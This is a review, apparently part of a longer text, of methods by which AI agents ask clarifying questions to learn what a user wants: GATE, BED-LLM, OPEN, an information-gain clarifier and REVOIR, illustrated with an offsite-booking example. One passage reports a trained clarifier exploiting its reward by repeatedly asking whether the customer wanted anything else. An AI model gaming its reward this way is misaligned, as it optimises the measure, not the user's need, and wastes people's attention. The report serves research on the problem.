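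Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about a field through the same elicitation as the experts, and these people produced plausible bodies of knowledge from common sense alone. This is a serious concern for intake design, because a good technique can extract orderly, confident answers from someone who has nothing to report. If the agent asks the manager ten questions about catering, it will get ten answers, even if she has never thought about it.

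### Letting a language model write the questions

Hiring an analyst costs too much for a small task like booking an offsite. Language models made this kind of questioning practical for such tasks, because a model can write each new question to suit the answers so far. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and called it generative active task elicitation, or GATE.

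The model receives a short description of what it has to learn, along with the exchange so far, and an instruction to write the most informative next question. The instruction also tells it to cover new ground, avoid jargon and keep the question "bite-sized". The model estimates for itself which question would be the most informative and uses no formula. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question:

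- Open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person likes articles about health and wellness.
- Invented cases for the person to judge, such as a made-up article on fusion cuisine. The model aims for cases that would be hard to predict from the answers so far.

The study's 388 participants were split into three groups. One described which online articles they would read, another when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and the third what a valid email address looks like. Each person spent up to five minutes either answering one kind of question or using another method. One of the other methods, used in all three groups, was writing a paragraph about their preferences. Participants then judged 16 new articles, 28 new situations involving bread or 54 new email addresses. GPT-4, which had also written the questions, read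 each person's answers or paragraph and predicted those judgements.

The score was the probability GPT-4 gave the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, the score was 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues recorded the improvement in this score minute by minute and took the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a method learns early.

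Questioning beat the written paragraph in 7 of 10 comparisons by this measure, and in 6 of 10 when only the final score counted. The statistically reliable gains were in articles and email addresses, while the differences for the bread could have been due to chance. People also found most of the questioning less mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

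In the email task, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote than with no information about them. This may be noise, but some people wrote rules they did not follow. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in .edu. Asking about an invented address that breaks such a rule can reveal an exception. In that task, invented cases were the only kind of question that reliably beat asking nothing.

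Invented cases can also bring out conditions a person would not think to state. In one exchange about the bread, the model described someone out of work who steals from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had little objection to that, but cared about the motive and said stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem.

A questioner who invents cases could also change what people want. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people the model had questioned with those of people who had written a paragraph instead. The share of "yes" answers was about the same in both groups, so the questions did not visibly change what people wanted on average, at least over five minutes.

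### What held up after 2023

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) republished the study under the same title but with a different emphasis. The 2023 version highlighted yes-or-no questions, which did better than the written paragraph in all three subjects. The 2025 version presents open questions as the strongest kind, equal to the paragraph on bread and better on the other two subjects. Both versions use data from the same 388 people, so the change reflects a new interpretation of the same results, and which kind of question works best remains unsettled.

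The newer version adds a test in which Mixtral, an open-source model, asked the open questions about articles and did about as well as GPT-4. It also reports that the advantage of questioning narrows by the end of the five minutes. Questioning gives a good picture of the person sooner, but further questions then add little. The model also needed tight limits, because when Li and colleagues let people converse freely with it in early trials, it repeated itself or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task. Current models are much better at long conversations, so such limits may matter less now.

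GATE's baseline was fairly weak, however, because a paragraph that someone writes unaided in five minutes is a poor record of what they want. Beating it does not make a model a good interviewer, and in the shopping experiments by Dai and colleagues, the typical model fell well short of human questioners. GATE's idea of having the model invent cases has held up best, because it addresses a weakness in what people report rather than in how well the model asks. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes that a model skip the questions and learn from what experts do.

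### A practitioner's method from 2026

People who work with agents every day have arrived at similar techniques by trial and error. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), which appeared in July, describes how Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, prepares a coding task. Shihipar found that the quality of the model's work now depends mainly on how well the user clarifies what the request leaves open, and divides the user's knowledge into four kinds:

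- Known knowns are what the request states. For the offsite, these are the team and the month.
- Known unknowns are things the person knows they have not settled, such as whether the trip is for planning or for rest.
- Unknown knowns are too obvious to write down, but the person would recognise them. The manager's budget and her liking for farmhouses both belong here.
- Unknown unknowns are things the person has never considered. The manager may not know that many large houses only take bookings of two nights or more.

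To find unknown unknowns, Shihipar asks the agent for a "blind spot pass". The user says how much they know about the subject, and the agent investigates and explains what they have overlooked. Unlike in a usual intake, the agent supplies information so that the person can form a view.

For unknown knowns, the guide recommends quick prototypes. Typically, the user asks for four "wildly different" designs of a page and reacts to them before the agent builds the page. Users who can't describe what they want can also point the agent to an existing example to imitate. Shihipar considers source code the best kind of example because it holds more detail than a screenshot. After the prototypes, the agent interviews the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall design.

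Showing a person prototypes helps if they would recognise the right one, as the manager recognises a farmhouse, but it helps much less if they have no basis for choosing. In one story in the guide, Shihipar was editing a video whose colours looked dull and asked Claude for several versions to choose from. Shihipar then realised that someone who knows nothing about colour grading can't tell which version is good, and had Claude explain the subject instead.

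The guide describes one skilled user's experience. It reports no experiment or figures, does not compare the techniques with a plain request, and comes from the company that sells the model. Its advice agrees with the older research in several places, particularly on concrete examples and on what people fail to mention. But the person has to know enough to ask for an interview or a blind-spot pass. The manager who types eight words about an offsite won't know to, so the agent has to start the intake itself.

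### An intake for the offsite, from first question to brief

The following intake combines these techniques. Their order is a sensible guess, because researchers have tested most of them separately and on other problems. The manager's answers are invented.

The agent looks things up before it asks. The team's calendars show two pairs of days when all nine people are free, one in the second week of March and one in the third.

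The agent opens with a short **structured interview**, one question at a time. It asks the manager the most she can spend, whether anyone needs anything particular in order to take part, and whether any dates are out even though the calendars look clear. She answers briefly that the limit is $6,000, one colleague uses a wheelchair, and the last week is out because the quarter closes. When the agent asks what the trip is for, she says "planning, I suppose, or maybe everyone just needs a break". The agent records the purpose as undecided and moves on.

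The agent then borrows from the **critical decision method** and asks her to describe an offsite that went wrong. She tells it about a hotel two years ago that everyone hated. On a second pass, the agent asks her to go through the day in order and say when she first noticed a problem. She says it was at lunch, when people sat at separate tables and opened their laptops. That evening, the colleague in the wheelchair could not join the others because the dining room was up a flight of stairs. The agent had already noted the wheelchair, but a venue with a ramp at the front door would have met that requirement as written. The agent will now check for wheelchair access to every room the team will use.

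Next, the agent shows her six real venues as quick **prototypes** and asks her to **think aloud** as she looks. She immediately rejects the airport hotel as "too far out" and lingers over the farmhouse with one long table. The agent records both reactions but treats her stated reason with caution, because the farmhouse is even further away.

The **repertory grid** helps explain the discrepancy. The agent picks the farmhouse, an artist's studio and a country-house hotel and asks which two belong together. She pairs the farmhouse and the studio because the team would have either place to itself. The agent then asks a **laddering** question, why that matters to her, and she answers that people only start talking properly once there are no strangers around. This fits what she said about the lunch, and the agent has some reason to trust it because it came up twice in different ways.

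The manager has also said "maybe by the sea", and the agent doesn't know how much weight to give it. As in GATE, it asks her about an **invented case**, a house on the coast that costs $6,600 but otherwise suits her. She refuses it because the finance department rejects anything over budget. She accepts a second invented case, an inland house for $5,000. The budget is therefore a firm limit, and a place by the sea is desirable but optional.

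The agent also asks for a **reference**, and she sends a link to a barn that another team in the company used last autumn. The agent finishes with a brief **blind-spot pass**, telling her that large houses often require a two-night stay and that an overnight trip may be difficult for people with young children. She had been picturing a single night without having decided on it, and she wants to ask the team first.

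The brief that results fits on half a page:

| Part | What the agent records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The team spends its time together, with no other guests around. | Past case, comparison of three venues, laddering |
| Limits | At most $6,000. The free days in the second or third week of March. No steps to any room the team will use, including the dining room. | Interview, calendars, past case |
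| Past cases | A hotel two years ago: separate tables at lunch, laptops open, one colleague unable to reach dinner. | Retelling in passes |
| Examples | Follow the farmhouse with one long table and the barn from last autumn. Avoid the airport hotel and the country-house hotel. | Reactions to venues, reference |
| Open points | Planning or rest. How many nights, if any. The sea, if it costs nothing extra. | Interview, blind-spot pass, invented cases |

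If no venue meets every entry, the agent can use the last column to decide what to give up first. The manager gave the budget as a fact and confirmed it in a test case, while the preference for the sea began as a passing remark, so the preference for the sea should go before the budget. The column also shows the manager where the agent has interpreted what she said. She never stated the goal in those words, so that is the entry she most needs to check before the agent books anything.

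## How does an agent choose the next question?

A designer ordered the questions in that intake before the agent talked to the manager. An agent that writes its own questions as it goes needs a way to compare them. Most methods score a question by how much its answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants.

### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose the agent has just received "Book an offsite for my team in March" and considers three purposes. It gives a work sprint, meaning two days of concentrated work on one project, a probability of 0.5, rest 0.3 and an event for clients 0.2. Entropy measures how uncertain this belief is:

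H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible intent, and the sum runs over all of them. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An agent that is sure of the intent has an entropy of zero. The three purposes contribute 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, for a total of 1.49 bits. Three equally likely purposes would give 1.58 bits, so the agent knows very little yet.

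The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy that will remain after the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Take the question "Is it a work sprint?" The agent expects a "yes" half the time, which would leave no uncertainty. A "no" would leave rest at 0.6 and a client event at 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average is 0.49, so the question gains 1.00 bit. The same sum for two other questions gives:

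| Question | Chance of "yes" | Bits left after "yes" | Bits left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a work sprint? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Do you need a meeting room? ("yes" for a sprint or a client event) | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Will clients attend? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

An agent can gain at most one bit from a yes-or-no question, and it gains the full bit when it considers both answers equally likely and the person answers reliably. The agent therefore asks about the sprint first. If the manager says no, either of the other questions will determine what the manager wants.

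### Uncertain answers and informative answers

The table assumes that the manager's purpose fixes her answer, but "work sprint" is jargon. Suppose managers who want one say "yes" only 80% of the time, and the others say "yes" 20% of the time. The agent still expects a "yes" half the time, but the gain falls from 1.00 bit to 0.28. The question about the meeting room, which she can answer easily, is now much better. Another way of writing the same formula shows why:

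gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the agent knew the intent)

The agent still has one bit of uncertainty about how she would answer the question about the sprint, but 0.72 bits of that is noise, because it would remain even if the agent knew her purpose.

An agent that asks about whatever it finds hardest to predict will waste some of its questions. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that is trying to learn someone's taste in films and asks about ice cream. The agent can't predict the answer, but it learns nothing from the answer about the person's taste in films.

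A similar choice arises when a person's preferences are related to one another. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, distinguish asking about the most uncertain preference from asking about the one that reveals most about the traits behind all of them. For the offsite, the odds may be 50-50 between hot and cold lunch and 70-30 between two meeting rooms. The agent should still ask about the room because, unlike the answer about lunch, that answer also bears on the projector, the timetable and the kind of venue.

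### When the intents and questions are free text

A real request doesn't come with three purposes and a probability for each. A language model can supply both, and Choudhury and colleagues set out a procedure for this. Its name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by their expected information gain. Here the experiments are questions:

1. The model lists possible intents that seem to fit the conversation so far.
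2. It checks each one against every earlier answer, discards those that conflict and treats the rest as equally likely.
3. It writes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and each intent, it forecasts how a person with that intent would answer, as a set of probabilities. The formula then gives the gain of each question.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest gain, records the answer and starts again.

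Choudhury and colleagues tested the procedure on Twenty Questions, using six models and 100 each of animals, celebrities and things as targets. GPT-4o identified 45% of the animals when it was simply told to ask informative questions, and 93% when it used the procedure. For things, which are more varied, its success rate rose from 34% to 64%. The average rise across all models and targets was 37 points.

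In a variation without the check against earlier answers, GPT-4o identified only 25% of the animals. In another, it saw the same candidate questions but picked the best one by its own judgement, and it identified 70%. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing the question by arithmetic. Current models may have better judgement than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the arithmetic may help them less.

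The procedure helped less with preferences than with Twenty Questions. Choudhury and colleagues gave simulated users 200 descriptions of taste in films, let the agent ask five questions and had a model rate its ten recommendations. The model rated these films higher than those recommended with plain prompting. Planning the offsite is more like recommending films than playing Twenty Questions, because what the manager wants has no agreed name and she can want it to different degrees.

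Other systems estimate the belief differently. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model outputs a probability for each intent on a list, then outputs new probabilities for each possible answer to a closed question. This is simpler, but it depends on the model updating its probabilities sensibly. When Choudhury and colleagues tried a related method, GPT-4o's success with animals fell from 93% to 70%. *CLAIM* (2026) uses no list of intents. Several models answer the request, and the system groups their answers by meaning. It favors the clarifying question whose simulated reply brings those answers closest to agreement, measured by the fall in entropy.

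All this calculation takes time. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) found that the procedure of Choudhury and colleagues took 2,376 seconds (about 40 minutes) per game, or at least two minutes per question. A model they trained to ask informative questions directly took 39 seconds per game. The manager will not wait two minutes between questions about a team outing, though faster hardware or a shorter list of intents would shorten the wait.

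### An early version: OPEN

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces an earlier system called OPEN, in which a small statistical model calculates the probabilities and a language model handles the wording. The paper tests OPEN on predicting which news articles a person would rather read.

GPT-4 first named ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. OPEN describes a person's taste with one weight per feature, and an article's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. At the start, OPEN treats each weight as equally likely to be positive or negative, and gives a wider range to the weights of features GPT-4 ranked highly.

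Each question offers two options with two features apiece, and the person picks one. The statistical model assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher score, but not always:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If option A scores one point more than option B, the person picks A about 73% of the time. Ten features give 45 possible options and 990 pairs, few enough for the program to compare by expected information gain. GPT-4 turns the best pair into an ordinary question with an invented article for each option. OPEN stores its estimate of the person's preferences as a large set of imaginary people, each with their own ten weights. After every choice, it gives more influence to the imaginary people who would probably have made that choice, then draws a new set from the reweighted one.

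Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the test. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The score was how much predictions of those choices improved, added up over the conversation as in GATE.

OPEN scored higher than the five alternatives. Its paired questions did better than pairs that GPT-4 wrote without any calculation. The statistical model also made better predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. This suggests that explicit calculation helped both in choosing questions and in using the answers.

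GPT-4's open questions, which people answered in their own words, did far better than either kind of pair when GPT-4 also made the predictions, but they still scored below the full system. Open questions may well have drawn out more, but Handa and colleagues could not test them with OPEN's statistical model, which cannot use free-text answers.

Participants in the study also ranked the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. OPEN's own estimates also predicted worse when the researchers reduced them to a ranking, so part of the problem is that a ranking leaves out how much each feature matters. If the manager correctly says that privacy matters more to her than the view, the agent still won't know how much extra she would pay for privacy.

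The study had only forty people per version and covered one subject and one language model. OPEN also never adds a feature during the conversation. If step-free access is not among the ten features at the start, the paired choices will never cover it.

### A clarifier for an agent at work

OPEN learns a person's tastes before anyone acts on them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same idea to agents in the middle of a task. The researchers used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline by calling software tools. They added a second, much smaller model, called a clarifier, which reads the record so far after each tool call and either asks the customer one question or asks nothing.

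Calculating the expected gain over every goal a customer might have is impractical. Deng and colleagues instead trained the clarifier on tasks whose true goal they knew, and rewarded it as follows:

reward = average log P(true goal, given the record, the question and the answer) − average log P(true goal, given the record alone)

Averaging over the word fragments of the written goal keeps long goals from counting more than short ones. The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal easier to predict, and zero if the clarifier asked nothing.

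In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. One candidate question is whether she still wants the grey sneakers. She repeats what she has already said, and the reward is −0.05. Another is how she wants to pay. She gives the gift card number, and the reward is 0.65, meaning each fragment of the true goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average.

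Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on shop tasks, then tested it with five agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives averages over the five agents.

| | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Larger clarifier without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 |
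| Trained clarifier | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier added a net 0.3 steps per task, because its questions saved the agents some fruitless work. The gain of 3.7 points is modest, and on the shop tasks it amounts to between one and two extra successes out of 115 for a typical agent. But success rose for all five agents in both settings, which would be unlikely if the clarifier made no difference.

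Missing information also caused only a small share of these agents' failures. Qwen3-8B, for example, completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague request, 17.8% with the clarifier, and 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. The clarifier therefore provided nearly all the improvement this agent could get from better information, and the agent failed most tasks for other reasons.

When Deng and colleagues made the clarifier ask more often, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell as it asked still more. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

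The reward was also easy to exploit. Early in training, the clarifier learned to ask repeatedly whether the customer wanted to add anything else, because the simulated customer revealed another piece of the goal each time. Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter simulated customer, who answers such questions with "No, that's all." A real manager would probably give the same answer, even if she had not yet mentioned the wheelchair or the budget.

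In Deng and colleagues' design, the model being trained also calculates its own reward, so the reward's scale can shift during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a similar reward but calculates it with a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the scale fixed.

### When the agent's belief is wrong

These calculations depend on the agent's probabilities, which language models are poor at producing. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers in a guessing game, and most of its replies named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, the model proposed Rosa Parks even though it had learned that the person was a man.

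Overconfidence can change which question looks best. If the agent gives rest a probability of 0.9 and the other two purposes 0.05 each, its uncertainty falls from 1.49 bits to 0.57. The expected information from the sprint question falls from 1.00 bit to 0.29, below the 0.47 bits from the meeting room question, and the agent may decide that neither question is worth the manager's time.

*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) avoids asking a language model to state probabilities. Where possible, its system estimates them from data or by counting a model's repeated answers. Sengupta also found that probabilities learned from one model's answers do not carry over to another model unless the planning allows for both. The manager is not a language model, so forecasts of her answers could be even less accurate. However, the procedure of Choudhury and colleagues kept its advantage in Twenty Questions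 when a different model gave the answers. Answers to factual questions about animals probably vary less between answerers than opinions about offsites do.

Better probabilities help an agent choose a question only if it uses them to make the choice. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) studied how models choose scientific experiments and found that better calibration improved the choice only when the system explicitly calculated the information gain.

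Leaving the person's real intent off the agent's list does more damage than giving it a poor probability. Suppose the manager is planning a farewell for a retiring colleague, which is not one of the three purposes the agent is considering. She says that the event is not a work sprint and that no clients will attend. The agent rules out two purposes and wrongly concludes that she wants rest, with an entropy of zero, even though its questions were efficient and her answers were truthful.

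Kriz and colleagues tested a version of this problem by training one model on a list of 100 varied animals and another on a list of 100 mammals. For the second model, "Is it a mammal?" had a gain of almost zero, because the answer was the same for every animal on its list. When both models then had to guess animals of all kinds, the first found 41.3% of them and the second 16.7%. The second model did worse even when the target was a mammal, so the first seems to have learned more useful distinctions in general from its varied list.

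An agent can reduce this risk by writing a new list of intents after each answer, as Choudhury and colleagues do. It could also reserve some probability for "none of these" and ask an open question, such as what the manager would like people to say about the trip afterwards. The open question may score badly in the formula because the formula only counts distinctions the agent has already thought of.

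### Questions that people find hard to answer

The formula can account for unclear answers, as the sprint example showed, but only if the agent anticipates the confusion. In one version of their test, Handa and colleagues showed people OPEN's chosen pair as a list of features instead of an ordinary sentence. One participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused," and the predictions became significantly worse, even though the underlying question was as informative as before.

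A pair of options with a high expected gain may also be an odd choice to give a person. The manager could struggle to choose between a seaside house with no meeting room and an airport hotel with a long table, since she wants neither, but the agent would still treat her choice as evidence about her tastes. This problem tends not to show up with simulated users, because a language model will fluently answer almost any question.

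### Looking one question ahead

With the methods so far, the agent mostly chooses each question for what that question's answer will reveal. But sometimes the answer to the best first question reveals nothing about the intent and only shows the agent what to ask next. For example, the agent might ask the manager whether anyone wrote a review of last year's offsite. It can't tell from either answer whether she wants work or rest this year, but after a "yes" it can ask for the review.

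Kriz and colleagues built a small medical puzzle with this structure, using 32 diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four of the tests fall into three groups of eight, and only one group is informative for any given patient. The last test identifies that group but gives no information about the disease. The researchers trained one model to choose tests by their immediate gain alone and another to take the next step into account as well.

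The second model learned to begin with the test that identifies the group. After one test, it named the right disease 3.1% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the first model. After five tests, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 30.2%. However, each model was trained only once, and the puzzle was designed to reward planning. In ordinary Twenty Questions, planning ahead added less than 0.02 bits of information per question.

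Exact planning takes much more computation with each further step the agent looks ahead. An agent with 20 possible questions and two answers to each has 40 branches to consider one step ahead, about 1,600 two steps ahead and about 64,000 three steps ahead. If a language model has to forecast the answer on every branch, planning three steps ahead is too slow for a live conversation.

Sengupta offers a method that takes less work, which is to change what the agent tries to find out. In the medical puzzle, the target would be both the disease and the informative group. The test that identifies the group then has a positive gain, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it. On the benchmark from which Kriz and colleagues adapted their puzzle, an agent using this kind of score always asked for the group first, with about 1/6,600 of the work of a three-step search.

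The method depends on a good description of the target. Sengupta also constructs a case in which adding one irrelevant detail to the description makes useless questions score highest. If the agent's list of possible intents for the offsite specifies the coach company, asking about it will count as progress.

### Informative questions that change nothing

An agent can calculate correctly from good probabilities and still choose the wrong question. Suppose the farmhouse suits both a work sprint and a rest, but a client event needs a hotel in town. If the agent asks nothing, it will book the farmhouse and be wrong 20% of the time.

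"Is it a work sprint?" still has the highest gain, at 1.00 bit. The agent books the farmhouse whichever answer the manager gives, because even if she says no, rest is more likely than a client event. The agent is therefore still wrong 20% of the time. "Will clients attend?" gains only 0.72 bits, but the answer determines which venue to book and removes the error.

Information gain counts every distinction between intents equally, whether or not it affects what the agent should do. An agent can instead score a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer should improve the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two measures coincide only under special conditions, including that there is no penalty for asking and that the agent learns nothing from its actions. Neither condition holds for a manager who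 has nine people to organise and a deposit to pay.

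## When should an agent stop asking and act?

An agent should ask a question only if it expects the answer to improve the result by more than the question costs. The improvement is the value of information:

value of information = expected result if the agent asks first − expected result if it acts now

The cost includes the person's time and attention, and any delay while the agent waits for a reply.

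### The offsite in numbers

Suppose the agent still gives a work sprint a probability of 0.5, rest 0.3 and a client event 0.2, and has found two venues. The table shows how the manager would rate each one out of 10.

| Venue | Work sprint | Rest | Client event | Average, weighted by the agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country house | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| City hotel | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.8 |

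If the agent acts now, it books the country house and expects a result of 8. If it knew the purpose for certain, it would always get 10, so asking questions can raise the expected result by at most 2.

Asking "Will clients attend?" is worth the full 2 because the agent can book the hotel after a "yes" and the country house after a "no", and it scores 10 either way.

Asking "Is it a work sprint?" raises the expected score to 8.8. If the answer is "yes", the agent books the country house and scores 10. If it is "no", the probability is 0.6 for rest and 0.4 for a client event, so the agent books the hotel, which would average 7.6 against 6 for the country house. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected score is the average of 10 and 7.6. The question was useless when each venue was either right or wrong, but it helps somewhat now that the hotel is a tolerable fallback.

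Asking "Do you need a meeting room?" would not improve the agent's choice. A "no" means the person wants rest, so the agent books the country house, as it would have without asking. After a "yes", both venues average 7.14, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

| Question | Information gain | Expected result | Expected result minus a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Will clients attend? | 0.72 bits | 10.0 | 9.5 |
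| Is it a work sprint? | 1.00 bit | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Do you need a meeting room? | 0.88 bits | 8.0 | 7.5 |

In this example, the best question is the one with the lowest information gain. If the agent asks it and learns that no clients are coming, it still has 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether the trip is for work or rest. It should stop asking anyway, because the country house suits both and further questions about the purpose would waste the manager's time.

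The decision also depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. If the agent gave a client event a 2% probability, asking about clients would be worth 0.2, and it would book the country house without asking. That is sensible if the estimate is right, but it could be a bad mistake if the agent is overconfident. High stakes can justify asking even about unlikely cases. If taking clients to a country house would lose the company a contract, and that outcome were rated −50 instead of 0, asking would be worth 1.2 even at 2%.

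The penalty for asking a question is harder to estimate. A penalty of 0.5 is a twentieth of the value of a perfect offsite, which is a lot for a question that takes ten seconds to answer. It may be too little if the manager is asleep and the agent has to wait until morning, though the agent can meanwhile do the work that doesn't depend on the answer. Agents already respond to crude hints about this penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues described the user as a busy executive.

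### When a correction costs less than a question

So far, the agent's booking has been final. Suppose instead that the manager sees the booking and can ask for a change. The agent books the country house, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise, she corrects it and the agent moves the event to the hotel. The expected result is 10, minus 0.2 times the cost of a correction. Asking about clients first gives 9.5, so booking first is better if a correction costs less than 2.5. The general rule, when a correction fully repairs the mistake, is:

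act first if: chance of being wrong × cost of a correction < cost of the question

The manager has to answer every question, but she has to correct the agent only when it is wrong. In this case, asking is better only if a correction takes her more than five times as much effort as an answer.

The booking is easy to correct while it is a free hold that nobody else has heard about, but it becomes hard to correct once the agent has paid a deposit and invited nine people. The agent can therefore keep corrections easy by holding the venue, showing it to the manager and paying only after she agrees.

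The rule also assumes that she notices the mistake. If she caught it only three times out of four, booking first would average 9.5 even with free corrections, which is no better than asking.

### How REVOIR makes the decision

Nobody gives an agent a table of ratings for every venue and purpose. REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, has a language model estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the paper from September 2026 that introduced it, sets out these steps:

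1. The model proposes several possible intents and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to one, are the agent's belief.
2. The model drafts the action it would take now and scores it against each intent. The average score, weighted by the belief and minus any cost, is the value of acting.
3. The model writes several candidate questions. For each one, it plays the person once per possible intent and writes the answer that person would give. For the offsite, it might play a manager who is planning a client event and answer, "Yes, two of our biggest clients."
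4. After each simulated answer, the model updates the belief, drafts the action it would then take and scores it. The average over all the answers, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the person can correct mistakes, the model also simulates corrections and adds the expected improvement, minus their cost, to the value of acting.
6. The agent asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting, then starts again. Otherwise it acts.

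The paper also proves that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer cannot lower the expected result for an agent that updates its belief correctly and then picks the best available action. In theory, such an agent has to stop only because of that burden. Real agents don't update and choose this well, and in the tests by Deng and colleagues, extra questions eventually stopped helping or did harm.

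Step 5 relies on a shortcut. In the tests with corrections, REVOIR set the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely intent. That would give 50% for the offsite, but the country house is wrong only 20% of the time because it suits both a sprint and a rest.

### What the tests of REVOIR found

One test used questions whose answer depends on what the person meant. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A simulated user held the intended meaning, and a model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first when its answer was final and then when the user could correct it.

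| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, scoring questions by information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Asking until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

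When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions as when the user could not. The total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.2 to 3.6 per conversation. That total rose for every other method that asked questions.

Ordinary reasoning scored nearly as well as REVOIR in both settings, so with this model REVOIR's main benefit was fewer interruptions when corrections were possible. With the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat every version of ordinary reasoning when the answer was final. The information-gain version came close but, with GPT-5.4-mini, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

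In a second test, the agent had to cook in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR, running on Llama 3.1 70B, satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

The 59% is for people whose preferences were among the examples in REVOIR's instructions, so the 56% for new people is the fairer figure. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, so part of its lead came from the examples of what other people had wanted. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked, even though that agent received far more answers. Its lead must therefore come partly from making better use of what it learned, not only from deciding when to stop asking.

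Neither test realistically penalized the agent for interrupting someone. The first penalized only messages that passed a word limit, so the agent could ask a short question without losing points. In the second, a question lost the agent 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The user also needed only a sentence to correct the agent, whereas a wrong booking can cost a deposit.

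The users were also simulated. Nine annotators read some of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 verdicts about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than simulated users do, partly because they settle for answers that miss what they meant.

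When an inattentive simulated user brushed off a fifth of the agent's requests with replies such as "just go with your best guess", REVOIR still scored best when the answer was final. But it looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the value of a question that only shows the agent what to ask next.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

More time to think may not help an agent notice ambiguity by itself. REVOIR tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with no special method for deciding when to ask. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether the question was clear.

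This is relevant to the shopping experiments by Dai and colleagues, who turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. Full reasoning might have helped those models use the answers they got, but might not have made them ask more. But the models in the REVOIR tests were small and cheap, so larger ones may behave differently.

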